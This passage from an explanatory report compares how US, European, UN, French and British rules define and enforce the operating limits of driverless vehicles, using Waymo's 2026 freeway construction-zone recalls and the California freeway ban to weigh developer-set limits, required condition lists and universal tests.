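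The revised rules also let the California DMV restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather when public safety requires it. The DMV has already barred heavy trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on the way to their ODD, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under a 2024 state law, emergency officials can send a company a temporary geofence, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. An official could use this to close a flooded underpass to a whole fleet, but only after someone has found the flooding.

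### European, UN and British rules

The main rules outside the United States cover different vehicles and have reached different stages.

| Rule | Vehicles covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver stands by | In force since January 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles without a driver | In force since September 2022 |
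| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain | Law since May 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| UN global rules on automated driving | Automated vehicles generally, including driverless ones | Adopted June 2026; due to take effect in 2027 |

UN Regulation 157 requires a system to be free of unreasonable risk within "declared boundaries," according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition. The manufacturer declares these boundaries. The regulation also requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather. The manufacturer must have a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as preventing the system from switching on, handing control back to the driver or slowing down. The approval authority assesses these strategies.

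A system with a top speed of 60 km/h (37 mph) must have a forward detection range of at least 46 meters. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25, a car needs about 57 meters to brake from 60 km/h. With only the minimum range, and allowing half a second to react, it would have to slow to about 50 km/h to stop in time. Safety in snow therefore depends more on the duty to adapt speed than on the required range.

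When the system reaches the edge of its ODD, it asks the driver to take over, and normally it is not allowed to begin its own emergency stop until at least ten seconds later. At 60 km/h the car covers about 167 meters in that time. If sudden snow prompted the request, the system has to drive those 167 meters in snow, even if the manufacturer excluded snow from the ODD.

The EU regulation goes further for driverless vehicles. The manufacturer still sets the boundaries of the ODD, but the regulation lists conditions that the system must recognize, including rain, snow, fog, light and the state of the lane markings. If the vehicle reaches a boundary, it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. A developer in the EU can therefore exclude snow from the ODD, but its safety case must still cover snow. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to what the floods of 2026 suggest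 is needed, although its list includes rain but not water on the road.

The EU regulation also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average speed of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that a vehicle meets the limit. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving around the clock would take more than a year to accumulate those hours. Because the limit applies to all operation combined, a vehicle could meet it while performing badly in snow.

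French law distinguishes the conditions that a driving system can handle, the conditions that the whole installation can handle (including roadside equipment and a control center), and the conditions on a particular route. The route has to fit within what the installation can do, so someone must compare the actual route with the ODD before service begins. A route through the Alps would be difficult to match with an ODD that excludes snow. For cars with a driver, the French traffic code also requires the system to request a handover when it predicts that its operating conditions will end during a maneuver.

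In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances its authorization covers. The government must write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no weather requirements, leaving them to the principles, regulations and individual authorizations. It will matter whether officials compare the vehicle with human drivers in each circumstance or on average, because a careful driver may be much safer than a robotaxi in sleet but much less safe on a dry night.

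From early 2027, countries that apply UN vehicle regulations should be able to use the UN's new global rules, which require a safety case. The United States does not apply those regulations, so the new rules will not affect American robotaxis unless US regulators write similar ones.

### Federal and state law in the United States

No US federal agency has to approve a driverless car's ODD before the car goes on the road. According to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition, federal officials said in 2016 that NHTSA might later issue performance tests for automated vehicles. In 2017, NHTSA only "encouraged" companies to define and document their ODDs. Its strongest everyday tool is the recall, which comes after something has gone wrong.

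Some members of Congress want to require more. The Stay in Your Lane Act, from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would require manufacturers to define an ODD and would forbid them to operate outside it. The SELF DRIVE Act, which House members introduced in 2026, would require a safety case but also limit the states' power to regulate how automated vehicles perform. Depending on the final wording, that could take away the authority California used in November. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

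State rules differ widely. Texas, where Aurora hauls freight and where the San Antonio flood happened, began requiring companies to obtain state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026. Applicants state that their vehicles can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. Colorado has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017 if they can comply with all applicable traffic laws. Neither state requires companies to prove anything about winter driving, so Waymo decided for itself how much snow was too much when it opened in Denver.

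City officials in Boston and Minneapolis have raised winter as a reason for caution, but this is a general objection, not a test that a car could pass. None of the rules described here, in the United States or abroad, requires a vehicle to complete a set of drives on snow. A company could propose an ODD that includes heavy snow and would then have to defend it, but the law doesn't specify how many tests are enough.

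### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction, which was unrelated to weather, shows how a regulator can change an ODD. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public freeway rides in November 2025.

On April 11, 2026, one of Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway. Five more did so on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway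 hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. It began installing the software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25.

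After the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 5, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. An officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo updated its software the same day to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had marked off with cones, according to the recall filing cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

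On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called their freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). The order covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). After the order became public on November 17, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

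On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers puts their scope at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and on November 30 it still had no remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police directing traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on November 6, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

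Road works are foreseeable, even though any single car rarely meets a closed lane in an awkward layout. Freeways were inside the permitted ODD and California's regulations name construction zones, so the developer had to be able to handle road works under either approach to validation. Waymo knew about the problem after April and had a remedy aimed specifically at it after June, so this failure is harder to explain than the one in San Antonio, where the company could at least say that it had not yet met such a flood.

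Waymo could not have confirmed the June fix by driving. The first 13 incursions took place over 38 days but on only three dates, and cars running the same software presumably made the same mistake at the same site on each date. That makes three episodes, or about one every 13 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 38 days without an episode to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Waymo's restrictions shortened the time its cars spent on freeways. Waymo started to return nine days after it began the update, so its confidence had to come mainly from simulation and test drives. In the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, it had 11 more incidents. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate per mile for either period, because Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove.

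### A wider limit than the hazard

The DMV banned all freeway driving, though most of it presumably caused no trouble. The cars were entering construction zones partly because they did not recognize them, so a ban on those zones alone would not have worked. Waymo could map planned closures, but crews can also put out cones on short notice or in a different place from the one planned. The DMV therefore needed a limit that the software could follow without recognizing the hazard, and a map can reliably show which roads are freeways.

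Waymo did much the same with floods in April. In both cases, the enforceable limit covered far more than the dangerous condition. Trips that would have used a freeway now take longer on city streets or go to a human driver. This affected Waymo's freeway customers in four states, although the mistakes happened in only two.

After the May incursions, Waymo's own committee restricted freeway driving, the company designed the remedy, and its cars were back on freeways within weeks. NHTSA received the paperwork, but Waymo did not have to convince the agency that the remedy worked. The November order, by contrast, keeps the cars off California's freeways until Waymo shows the DMV that its correction is effective. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards, and has given no timeline.

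A second case suggests that regulators should check a company's remedy before relying on it. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an earlier software update that was supposed to make Waymo's cars wait for stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that the cars committed most of their violations after Waymo said the update was in place. Both cases involve a vehicle or crew signaling drivers to stop or keep out, and in both the company believed for a time that it had solved the problem.

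The ban could still be too strict. The DMV has not published a numerical threshold for "reliably," and if it requires a car that never enters a closed lane, it may never approve one. Human drivers also hit cones, and some kill road workers. The fair comparison would be with how often human drivers enter closed lanes at speed, but probably no one has a good count, since most of these incidents produce no crash report.

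### Whose list it should be

The simplest arrangement leaves the list of conditions to the developer, who knows most about the vehicle. Some reliance on the developer is unavoidable if, as the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium argues, testing cannot reveal a vehicle's full ODD. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the details private. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition points out that a precise description of the hazards a system can handle reveals what its sensors can detect, probably the data that companies guard most closely.

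But a developer's list can leave out conditions its engineers never considered, and an outsider may not notice. The ministry also warns that if the ODD describes what the system can do, each developer will describe it in terms that suit its own sensors, and regulators will struggle to compare two companies or write a standard for both. One company might set its fog limit by visibility in meters and another by the share of laser pulses that return.

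A regulator can reduce both problems by writing a minimum list of conditions, such as snow, fog and closed lanes. For each one, every developer would have to state whether the vehicle drives in it and, if not, how the vehicle recognizes the condition and what it does next. California's examples and the EU's list already do part of this. A company could still exclude snow, so a Phoenix robotaxi would not have to be capable of winter driving.

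Events in 2026 show the weakness of this approach. California's 2018 examples include construction zones, but Waymo's cars still drove into them. The examples don't include floodwater, which Waymo's cars failed to handle in Texas. Regulators that rely on a list therefore need to demand good evidence for each entry and revise the list after each new kind of failure. They would also have to set numerical limits, because "snow" covers both a dusting on a warm road and a foot of snow on an unplowed one. A developer that declares only "light snow" tells a rider in Denver very little about when the car can operate.

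The third option is a test that every vehicle must pass, whatever its developer proposes. It doesn't depend on the developer's candor, and the public can understand it because human drivers have to pass a test too. For driving in bad weather, though, a universal test has the same fault as the broadest worst-case validation, because it would keep a car out of Phoenix for failing in a blizzard, even though Phoenix doesn't have blizzards. Developers could also tune their software to the test. An examiner can reasonably assume that a person who parks well on one street will park well on another, but Waymo's repeated incursions suggest that this assumption wouldn't hold for driving software.

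It makes more sense to test every car on how it handles leaving its ODD than on how it drives in the worst conditions. Any robotaxi may meet deep water, so regulators could reasonably require every developer to show that its car stops before the water and doesn't park in it. This test would accept the limits each developer sets and check whether its car stays within them.

Even a small test would catch some failures. If Waymo's cars responded to deep water on faster roads the same way each time, a regulator would have seen the flood defect within a few runs. If cars entered a closed lane in one of every 20 encounters, 30 runs would reveal the problem about 79% of the time. If they did so only once in 1,000 encounters, the same 30 runs would reveal it only 3% of the time, and the regulator would have to rely on the developer's larger body of evidence.

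A short official test can expose a gross defect but cannot show that failures are rare. Its results would also go out of date quickly. Waymo, for example, changed its software on November 6 and had three more incursions on November 9. A regulator could rerun the known failures after every major update, most in simulation and a few on a track. That would require access to each company's software, which companies would probably resist giving.
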